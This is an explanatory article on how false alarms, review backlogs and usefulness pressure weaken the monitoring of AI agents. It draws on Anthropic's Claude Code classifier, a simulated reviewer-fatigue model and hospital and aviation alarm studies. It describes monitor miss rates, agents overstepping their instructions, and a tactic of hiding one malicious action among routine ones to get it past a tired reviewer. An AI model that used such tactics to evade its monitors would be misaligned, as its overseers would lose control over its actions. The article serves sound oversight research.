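# How false alarms, review backlogs and pressure to be useful weaken the monitoring of AI agents

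## How an AI agent is monitored, and why alerts have a price

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task in a loop. The model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, receives the result and plans again. Agents write and run code, search company files and answer customers. Because they act directly on working systems, a mistake can delete a database or expose a password before anyone has reviewed the agent's actions. Companies that deploy agents therefore put monitors on them. A monitor is a program, a model or a person that checks an agent's actions and can flag them. A flag that calls for a response is an alert.

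Each alert takes someone's time to review. When unsafe actions are rare, most alerts are also false, and people who receive many false or trivial alerts pay less and less attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. Operators also feel usefulness pressure. Interruptions, refusals and delays lose them users, revenue or output, so they always have a reason to want fewer of them. A monitoring system under these pressures can keep running while it catches less and less. Hospitals, banks and NASA all faced versions of this problem before today's AI agents existed.

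### The path of one action

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), perhaps meaning only the copies on her own machine. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. This case comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor that the AI company Anthropic built for its coding agent.

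In the general design, a monitor gives an action a suspicion score, which is higher the more likely the action is to be unsafe. The action runs if its score is below a set threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor raises a flag. Depending on the system, the action may then be blocked, held until a human or a second check has decided (deferral), or handled in a more cautious mode, such as a weaker model or manual approval (fallback). Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the amount of checking an agent needs to the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can undo them, and the tools and memory the agent has. A bank transfer, for example, calls for closer checking than a draft summary.

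Claude Code's monitor follows this pattern but lets some actions skip the check. Actions that only read files pass automatically, as do edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can review and reverse later. The deletion command fits neither category, so it goes to a classifier, a language model that approves or blocks it. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If this first check flags the command, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, because Anthropic did not want the agent to talk it into a bad decision.

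Here the request was vague and the deletion irreversible, so the classifier blocks the deletion. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and tries a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the human. If no human is available, it ends the process. This classifier produces verdicts without a numerical score, so the wording of its final instruction acts as its threshold, and more cautious wording leads to more flags.

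### What the operator sees

Operators who run thousands of agents cannot follow every action, so they watch summary figures on a dashboard: the alert rate, the backlog of alerts awaiting a decision, the fallback rate, and monitor disagreement (the share of actions on which two monitors give different verdicts).

A rising alert rate is hard to interpret by itself. The agents may be behaving worse, there may be more of them, or a model update may have changed their ordinary behaviour in ways that set off the monitor. A growing backlog is easier to interpret, because it means that alerts are arriving faster than review capacity, the number of alerts that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Security operations centres, where analysts watch company networks for attacks, have the same problem. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security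 Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which no analyst reached a decision. They consider alert fatigue to have set in when any of three measures exceeds what the site can tolerate: the uninvestigated rate, the rate of false alarms, or the loss of analyst accuracy over a shift.

When two monitors disagree about whether an action is safe, one of them is wrong. If disagreement rises from 2% to 8%, then on at least 8% of all actions at least one monitor is now wrong, and the dashboard doesn't show which. A slower check that keeps overruling a quick filter may be catching real mistakes, and a system that often falls back may be suitably cautious, but monitor disagreement and the fallback rate aren't enough to confirm either.

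A count of overruled flags mixes false alarms with dangerous actions that were rightly flagged, as Anthropic's test results for its two-stage classifier show. On 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, the quick filter flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the slower check cut that to 0.4%. The company also tested the system on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The quick filter missed 6.6% of these, and adding the slower check raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic did not present these results as a measure of disagreement between the two stages, but they imply that most of the overruled flags were false alarms and that a few (roughly five of the 52 cases, a small sample) were dangerous actions the filter had caught.

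Agreement between monitors is also weak evidence that they are right. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, warn that a language model acting as judge can make the same errors as the agents it is judging. Agents that share a base model tend to share its blind spots, and two monitors with the same blind spot will miss the same problems, so their agreement will give no sign of the error.

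Falling back to a more cautious mode creates problems for reviewers or users. If that mode requires manual approval, each fallback gives reviewers more work and less time for each case. If it uses a weaker model, users get poorer results, often on harmless tasks, and press the operator to relax the monitor. By then, a mode meant for exceptions has become routine, perhaps without anyone finding out whether the agents or the monitor changed.

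### The arithmetic of rare events

Three rates describe how well a monitor does. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Recall is the share of unsafe actions that it flags; the rest are misses. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to concern unsafe actions. Recall and the false positive rate depend on the monitor and its threshold. Precision depends on something else as well, namely how common unsafe actions are in the first place:

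precision = (recall × unsafe actions) ÷ (recall × unsafe actions + false positive rate × harmless actions)

At a hypothetical company, AI agents perform 100,000 actions a day, of which 20 are unsafe. The company's monitor has a recall of 90%, so it flags 18 of the unsafe actions. Its false positive rate is 2%, so it also flags about 2,000 of the 99,980 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the day's roughly 2,018 alerts are for unsafe actions. The reviewers can examine only 500 alerts a day, so the company raises the threshold for flagging an action.

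| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.4% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Alerts | about 2,018 | about 412 |
| Alerts about unsafe actions | 18 | 12 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Growth of the backlog | about 1,518 | none |
| Unsafe actions missed | 2 | 8 |

Raising the threshold increases misses from 2 a day to 8, but the dashboard doesn't show this because missed actions raise no alerts. It does show that the backlog has stopped growing and precision has tripled, so the change looks like a complete success. The monitor may even appear to be catching more, because reviewers now read every alert and find 12 unsafe actions a day. Under the lower threshold, they would have found four or five by reading a random 500 of the 2,018 alerts.

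The low precision is due more to the rarity of what the monitor is looking for than to a bad monitor. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this point about network security, starting with a medical test. If the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. This is because the 1% of healthy people who test positive vastly outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is judging the alarm by the accuracy of the test and forgetting how rare the condition is.

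Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions, making unsafe events ten times rarer than in the company above. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the share falls to about 58%. If the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine even at perfect recall. Axelsson thought nobody would bother to respond at that point, though he did not test this. The same arithmetic applies to agents. For half of the invented company's alerts to be real at 90% recall, its monitor could flag no more than about one harmless action in 5,500.

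Real installations can be worse than the example. Ndichu and colleagues report that at one large security operations centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, had any link to a true attack.

### Every threshold is a compromise

Changing a monitor's alert threshold trades missed detections against false alarms. At one extreme, the monitor flags everything, with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 100%. At the other, it raises no false alarms but is useless because it flags nothing. Improving both rates at once takes a better monitor. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in network security, where so few users are hackers that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

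So no threshold is simply the safe one, and raising it is sometimes right. The invented company may have been right to raise its threshold, depending largely on what happens to the alerts that nobody reads. If agents carry on while their alerts wait in the queue, the change looks better, because reviewers see 12 unsafe actions a day with the higher threshold and only four or five with the lower one. The company could have done at least as well by keeping the lower threshold and sorting the queue by suspicion score, since reviewers would have seen the 412 most suspicious alerts first and had time for 88 more. If the monitor instead holds every flagged action until someone decides, the lower threshold stops 18 unsafe actions a day but also strands about 1,500 actions, nearly all of them harmless, which few businesses would tolerate for a week.

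The harm a miss can do also matters. Six more misses a day are tolerable if the agents draft web pages and anyone can restore the old version, but may not be if the agents move money. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that humans handle irreversible or unfamiliar ones. Anthropic judges its own 17% miss rate against what the user would otherwise do. It is a large improvement for someone who would have switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

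Relaxing the monitor is defensible if the operator has some idea of what it will now miss. The operator can learn this only by looking beyond the alerts, for instance by reviewing a sample of unflagged actions or planting known bad ones to see whether the monitor flags them.

### What an alert costs

Monitoring costs money even before a human gets involved. The opinion article *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check the identities and credit histories of new clients. Logging every step of every agent would be too expensive to be practical. Using a model to check the traffic for problems also takes computing power, though engineering can reduce how much. Anthropic cut the overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by checking all traffic lightly and reserving the more compute-intensive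 analysis for the small share that looked risky.

Human review has no such shortcut, because somebody at the bank must still decide whether a flagged agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one, and that takes knowledge of lending as well as practice in sorting alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies currently decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets rather than the risk of each deployment. They offer no survey to support this, but the complaint is common. The US standards agency drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers to list the obstacles to monitoring AI systems in use (NIST, 2026). They include the difficulty of scaling human monitoring alongside rapid rollouts, competitive pressure against necessary oversight, and cost.

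Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for what happens when agents produce more than their reviewers can examine. Reviewers come to over-trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to spot errors. Saturation can be well advanced before any failure gets through. The framework proposes a fixed ceiling on each reviewer's load. When alerts exceed it, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

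Those remedies all cost output or money, and the bill arrives at once. Organisations have cheaper ways to make a backlog go away.

### Four responses to too many alerts

They can raise the threshold, as the invented company did. One such change may be sound. But if the company now doubles its agents' workload and the share of unsafe actions stays the same, the higher threshold yields about 824 alerts a day against a capacity of 500, and the case for raising it again is as strong as before. Threshold creep is a series of small relaxations like this, made to reduce workload or friction without measuring what the monitor now misses.

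They can suppress the monitor by silencing or disabling it, after which its alert threshold no longer matters. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts in security centres write blanket rules that discard whole classes of alert. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with the permission checks bypassed.

Reviewers can approve requests without reading them. This clears the backlog without changing the alert rate, so on the dashboard it looks the same as fast, competent review. The same Anthropic post reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Part of that gap may exist because most single actions are harmless and plans are easier to improve on. Many users approving requests without reading them would also produce such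 a gap.

They can also reclassify the signal as normal. People still receive and read the alert, but they no longer treat it as a warning because it has come many times before and nothing happened. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in her study of the Space Shuttle programme. It is the hardest of the four responses for the people involved to notice, since each of them can point to a record of past alerts that came to nothing.

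## Experiments on false alarms, rare targets and tired reviewers

One part of alert fatigue is the cry-wolf effect, in which people begin to ignore true alarms after many false ones. Psychologists have studied it mostly in laboratories, by giving students a demanding task and sounding alarms of varying reliability while they work. This is similar to the job of reviewing an AI agent's alerts between other duties, though the students have little at stake.

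### Ignoring alarms in proportion

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a task that required concentration and coordination, and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. The rest tended to respond to all of the alarms or to none. Bliss (1993) reports in his dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also modestly changed how often students responded.

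Probability matching works badly when a student can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and she responds to a random 25% of them, she ignores 75% of the true ones. She also makes the right decision only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), compared with 75% if she ignored every alarm.

A better rule takes account of what each error costs. Let p be the precision of the alarm, L the loss from ignoring a true alarm and F the cost of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile if

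p × L > (1 − p) × F

When only 1% of alarms are true, responding to every alarm is the best policy if ignoring a true one does more than 99 times as much harm as a needless response. This is easily the case for an agent that could delete a company's database. A reviewer who matched probabilities would ignore 99 alarms in 100, including nearly all the true ones. That prediction is an extrapolation, because Bliss and his co-authors tested no alarms that were true less than 25% of the time.

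Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested alarm systems in which as few as 10% of alarms were true. They ran four experiments with 256 people in total. In the first, 56 students did a simulated quality-control job with the help of an alarm and could not check whether it was right. When half of the alarms or fewer were true, most students settled on one of two strategies, both of which left a significant number of alarms unanswered. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but were clearly slower when only 25% were.

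Ignoring alarms can benefit the person who does it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task similar to flying while a cockpit display alerted them to nearby aircraft. As the display gave more false alerts, the pilots complied with it less and did better at tracking. Someone who approves an agent's requests without reading them has the same incentive, because they can spend the time saved on work that a manager can see.

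False alarms may also make people trust a silent alarm less. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means leaving things alone when it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this theory in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that they published as a journal article in 2007. Misses lowered only reliance, but false alarms lowered both. Other experiments have supported the theory, so the question is still open. If Dixon and colleagues are right, people using a monitor that raises many false alarms will ignore some of its alerts and also spend time checking for themselves when there is no alert.

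When people monitor AI agents, false alarms probably affect reviewers' trust far more than misses do, because reviewers see false alarms all day but learn of a miss only if someone discovers the damage and traces it back.

### When people can check the alarm

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants could check each alarm against the underlying data, though this took time from another task. The cry-wolf effect became much smaller. It stayed small in the third experiment, which made each check more laborious. In the fourth, participants had an additional task, and the extra workload changed how they responded. A reviewer who can open an agent's full log should therefore do better than one who sees only a yes-or-no prompt, provided a growing backlog doesn't take away the time needed to read it.

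The main evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where a conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may soon come closer together than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They found that 47% of the alerts were false, and that the rate differed between facilities. If the cry-wolf effect had been present, controllers at facilities with more false alerts should have missed more of the true ones or responded to them later. Wickens and colleagues found neither, and aircraft did not come too close more often at those facilities. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

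These were professionals doing their real jobs, so the result deserves more weight than any single experiment on students. But it compares only five facilities, which may have differed in staffing, traffic or other ways. The controllers' early action also suggests that false alerts did so little harm because the controllers were already watching the aircraft, and the alert was a second check on a situation they understood. Someone who reviews an AI agent's actions, by contrast, has often not been following the agent and first learns of a problem from the alert.

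The controllers' alerts were also much more likely to be true than many alerts about AI agents are likely to be. About 53% were true, compared with under 1% at the invented company with the lower threshold. Some air traffic systems produce a much higher share of false alerts than the five facilities did. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system to be false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisances. They based this partly on how often controllers responded, so a true alert could count as a nuisance if a tired controller ignored it.

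A low response rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers didn't respond to most of the alerts it covers, but many of those alerts were very brief. Laboratory results are also mixed. In the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable.

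The cry-wolf effect is therefore real but not inevitable. It seems most likely when precision is low, when people know nothing about the situation except that an alarm has sounded, and when they have other work to do. All three conditions are common in the review of AI agents.

### Missing what rarely appears

A reviewer who opens every alert can still fail to recognise the dangerous one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This rare-target effect, which psychologists also call the low-prevalence effect, occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers too.

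In a later experiment, Wolfe and his co-workers asked people to find guns and knives in simulated X-rays of luggage. People missed a considerably larger proportion of the weapons as the share of bags containing them fell from 50% to 2%. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) explains that this was mainly because people became less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon. In effect, they had raised their own threshold, as an operator might raise a monitor's.

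For a reviewer of AI agents, the relevant rate is the monitor's precision, the share of alerts that are unsafe actions. At the invented company, precision was 0.9% with the lower threshold, and people in the 2005 experiment missed 30% of targets when targets were about that rare. The higher threshold tripled precision, which might have made reviewers somewhat more alert. This possible benefit of raising the threshold is missing from the earlier arithmetic, which counted every unsafe action that reviewers examined as recognised. The size of the benefit is unknown because nobody in these experiments was reading agent logs.

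Fleck and Mitroff (2007) replied that many of the misses were hasty key presses. After a long run of images without a target, people get used to pressing the "absent" key and may press it before they finish looking. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, the rare-target effect shrank when Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their last response. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation only in some circumstances.

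If Fleck and Mitroff are right, a short delay between approval and execution would help, because a reviewer who approves a deletion by reflex could cancel it before the agent acts. An undo button offered after the deletion would work only if the files were backed up.

Other findings suggest that haste is only part of the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven ways that Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the effect. Two of these, forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together, didn't help. The only change that led people to find more rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and participants got feedback on their answers, but this also led them to raise more false alarms.

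The bursts resemble seeded tests, in which operators of AI agents can plant known bad actions among the agents' real actions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that planting targets and giving feedback improved detection. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, inserting known cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen the images. Planted cases may keep reviewers alert as well as measure how many bad actions they miss, but the evidence that they keep reviewers alert is mixed.

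### Standards that shift with the cases

In other experiments, people have responded to rarity in the opposite way, by widening what they counted as a target. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked them to decide whether each dot was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, this share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

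Students still widened their definition of blue when Levari and colleagues told them in advance that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked students to judge consistently and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The same thing happened with more complex judgments, in one study where 48 people judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening and in another where participants played members of an ethics board and decided on 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

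Lyu and colleagues, including Levari, suspected that feedback explained the conflict with the rare-target effect. They repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people, who judged dots both with and without being told after each answer whether they were right. As the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people called fewer ambiguous dots blue when they got feedback, as the rare-target effect predicts, and more when they did not.

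Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate. With feedback, people see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying "blue". A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, confirmed the effect of feedback. But here people widened their standard only if they did the part without feedback first. Those who started with feedback kept the stricter standard they had learned.

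Reviewers may shift in the opposite direction if agents begin to misbehave more often, approving borderline actions that they would have rejected before. Levari and colleagues found an analogous effect in an experiment with 22 students. As the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, the students became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. However, Levari and colleagues tested a rising share only with coloured dots, and not with faces or research proposals, which are closer to a reviewer's work.

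If alerts are rising only because the monitor is raising more false alarms, unsafe actions make up a smaller share of what the reviewer sees. The main result of Levari and colleagues would then predict that the reviewer becomes stricter and rejects more harmless actions. An operator needs to know why the alert rate has risen before applying either result.

Reviewers of AI agents usually get feedback on only one kind of error. A programmer will complain at once if they block a harmless request, but a harmful action they approve may go unnoticed for months. This one-sided feedback seems likely to push reviewers towards approval, since nearly all the mistakes they hear about are false alarms. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, because they gave feedback on every answer.

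### A model in which more review makes a system less safe

None of these experiments measured how a reviewer's attention declines as an AI agent's requests for approval pile up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents a simple model of this decline. In the model, a monitor scores a coding agent's actions from 0 to 100 and sends a human those that reach a threshold, which Turan calls "escalation". The escalation rate is the share of actions sent to the human.

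The model uses 125 actions that Turan chose for their difficulty, such as installing an unfamiliar software package or running a disguised command to delete files. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The 83 actions in the last two groups count as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the others.

The simulated reviewer's attention follows this formula:

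r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews. After that, the probability falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays. The formula has no term for rest, so the reviewer never recovers.

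A dangerous action can get through because the monitor lets it run or because the tired reviewer approves it. As the escalation rate rises, the first kind of failure becomes rarer and the second more common. Turan tried different thresholds to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the human reviews everything |
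|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending everything to the human was less safe than sending about two thirds to three quarters. Safety rose with the escalation rate up to a point and then fell. Turan also compared policies without any fatigue, counting a missed action of the worst kind as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy by that measure was to escalate almost everything, so the case for escalating less depends on the reviewer's fatigue.

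Even when reviewers are tired, escalating fewer actions helps only if the monitor's scores are good enough to pick out mostly harmless ones to skip. An exhausted reviewer in the model still catches 20% of dangerous actions, while nobody catches those that run automatically. Taking actions out of the queue at random would therefore let more dangerous ones through on average.

The invented company could have changed the result by sorting its queue by suspicion score. Low-scoring actions at the end would then take no attention away from the earlier ones, so under the formula it would be safest to review everything. Live approval requests can't be sorted this way, because the agent is waiting for an answer to each one.

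An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer capacity of 25. When the monitor escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious action had a 40% chance of approval among 50 routine actions. When the monitor escalated only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 routine actions. With about 250, it succeeded around 80% of the time under either policy.

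All these results come from running scored actions through a simulated reviewer. Turan observed no human reviewers, and says that the upside-down U follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. The idea of a reviewer who tires as cases pile up comes from earlier work, and Turan's contribution is to apply it to AI agents.

The 64% figure is also not a reliable estimate for a real deployment, because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, whereas unsafe actions are normally rare. The labels also reflect one person's judgment. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, and their labels agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45.

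The most important assumption is how quickly attention falls. If real reviewers tire much more slowly than the formula assumes, or recover after a break, they could examine many more actions before extra ones did harm. Turan proposes a study of human reviewers to measure this.

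## Hospital alarms and the sepsis model that was switched off

Hospitals have monitored patients' hearts electronically since the late 1960s. In a modern intensive care unit, a bedside monitor tracks each patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It sounds a tone or shows a message when a reading crosses a limit or its software detects an abnormal rhythm, and a nurse then has to work out whether the patient is in danger. Nurses do this professionally, unlike the students in most laboratory studies of false alarms, and a patient can die if they miss an alarm.

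### Two and a half million alarms in a month

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm recorded in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

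Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the patient's other signals. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the blood pressure trace kept pulsing. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false, so precision was about 11%. Medical papers often call a figure like 88.8% the false positive rate, which is a different measure. Drew and colleagues could not calculate that rate, or recall, because they checked only alarms that had gone off. Earlier studies found that 86% to 99.5% of alarms from such monitors were false, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*.

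One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. This patient's heart signal was weak in most of the electrode readings, so the monitor kept missing heartbeats that were plainly visible in another reading. Even if all 5,725 of those alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too, so this patient alone doesn't explain the overall result.

Many true alarms were not useful either. The nurse scientists confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can lead to cardiac arrest. This count excludes one patient whose implanted device corrected each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Researchers call an alarm non-actionable if it needs no response, either because it is false or because it is true but unimportant.

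Some of the excess alarms came from settings nobody had adjusted. One patient had a long-standing irregular heartbeat and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, while the hospital's default alarm limit was 130. Staff could have raised the limit to 150 for this patient and silenced the alarm for the irregular rhythm, which they already knew about. They did neither, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

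These numbers matter because real alarms sometimes go unanswered. Drew and colleagues describe a patient's death at a prestigious medical centre, reported in the press in 2010, that followed repeated alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a safety alert in 2013 that counted 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Of these, 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. Hospitals reported most of the events voluntarily, so the true number was almost certainly higher. For the same reason, the count can't show how often such events happen or whether they are becoming more common. Hospitals are also more likely to report a death than a near miss, which makes the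 events look deadlier than they typically are. Some of the events had causes other than alarm fatigue, such as alarms that had the wrong settings, were switched off or were too quiet to hear.

### Do false alarms make staff respond less?

The claim that staff ignore alarms because most are false needs more evidence than a high rate of false alarms. The patients with the most alarms are often the sickest, and their nurses may respond slowly because they are busy.

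Bonafide and colleagues (2015) tested the second claim in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and found that 87% of alarms about patients' condition were non-actionable in intensive care, and 99% were on an ordinary ward. They also timed the nurses' responses to alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. In both units, nurses responded more slowly if the same patient had set off 30 to 79 non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours than if there had been fewer, and more slowly still after 80 or more.

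This is good evidence that responses slow down in real hospitals, but it does not show why. Bonafide and colleagues did not account for workload and called for studies that would. A nurse may also respond more slowly because of what she has learned about a particular patient. If she has checked a restless child six times and found a loose sensor each time, she has some reason to finish what she is doing before the seventh check, though the delay is still dangerous if that alarm is real.

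Other evidence shows that inadequate responses to alarms are common, but not why they happen. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses silenced, ignored, deactivated or responded late to about 58% of alarms. The share was 61% before the nurses received a manual on managing alarms and 53% afterwards. In *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, five of the 22 nurses who wrote comments described a tendency to ignore alarms.

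### Overload or loss of sensitivity

Doctors face a similar problem on their computers. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. Their software displayed more than 1.2 million reminders, such as a note that a patient was due for a flu vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

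Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what is useful, and the remedy is fewer useless alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which a repeated alert loses its effect as people get used to it, and a new design or message might help.

The results favoured the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw in a year made no difference.

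Ancker and colleagues tracked six newly introduced reminders to look for desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. It probably dropped because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. The clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so they may have become desensitised to alerts in general before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence for overload is also disputed, since a review of earlier research found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share clinicians overrode.

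The 30% figure also compares clinicians with one another, so it doesn't show that a particular doctor will accept fewer reminders after the software adds one. Rejecting a reminder can be the right decision, since the doctor may know something that isn't in the record. Timing also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose.

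If overload is the main problem, operators of AI agents should remove duplicate alerts before they raise the alert threshold. Clinicians who had already overridden a drug warning for a patient overrode 99.9% of repeats, so the repeats took up attention and hardly ever changed a decision. Deciding what counts as a duplicate is difficult, though, because the same command to delete a folder may be harmless on a test system and disastrous on the live one.

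### Relaxing the limits without losing patients

Boston Medical Center sharply cut its alarms while checking for harm. Whalen and colleagues (2014) describe the project in *Novel approach to cardiac alarm management on telemetry units*. Staff on a general ward found that most audible alarms were warnings about slow or fast heart rates. These stopped by themselves when the reading returned to normal, so a nurse could wait for the noise to end without looking at the patient.

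The hospital widened the heart rate limits to 45 and 130 beats a minute, so that small departures from normal no longer set off the alarm. It also reclassified the remaining heart rate alarms as crisis alarms, which meant a nurse now had to view and act on each one. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from nearly 88,000 a week to about 10,000.

The hospital looked for adverse events connected with missed heart problems and found none. Emergency calls for resuscitation fell by half. These results are encouraging, but such emergencies are rare on a single ward, so the number of calls could easily halve by chance, and a small increase in risk could go unnoticed. The project also compared the ward only with its own past, and other things may have changed in the meantime.

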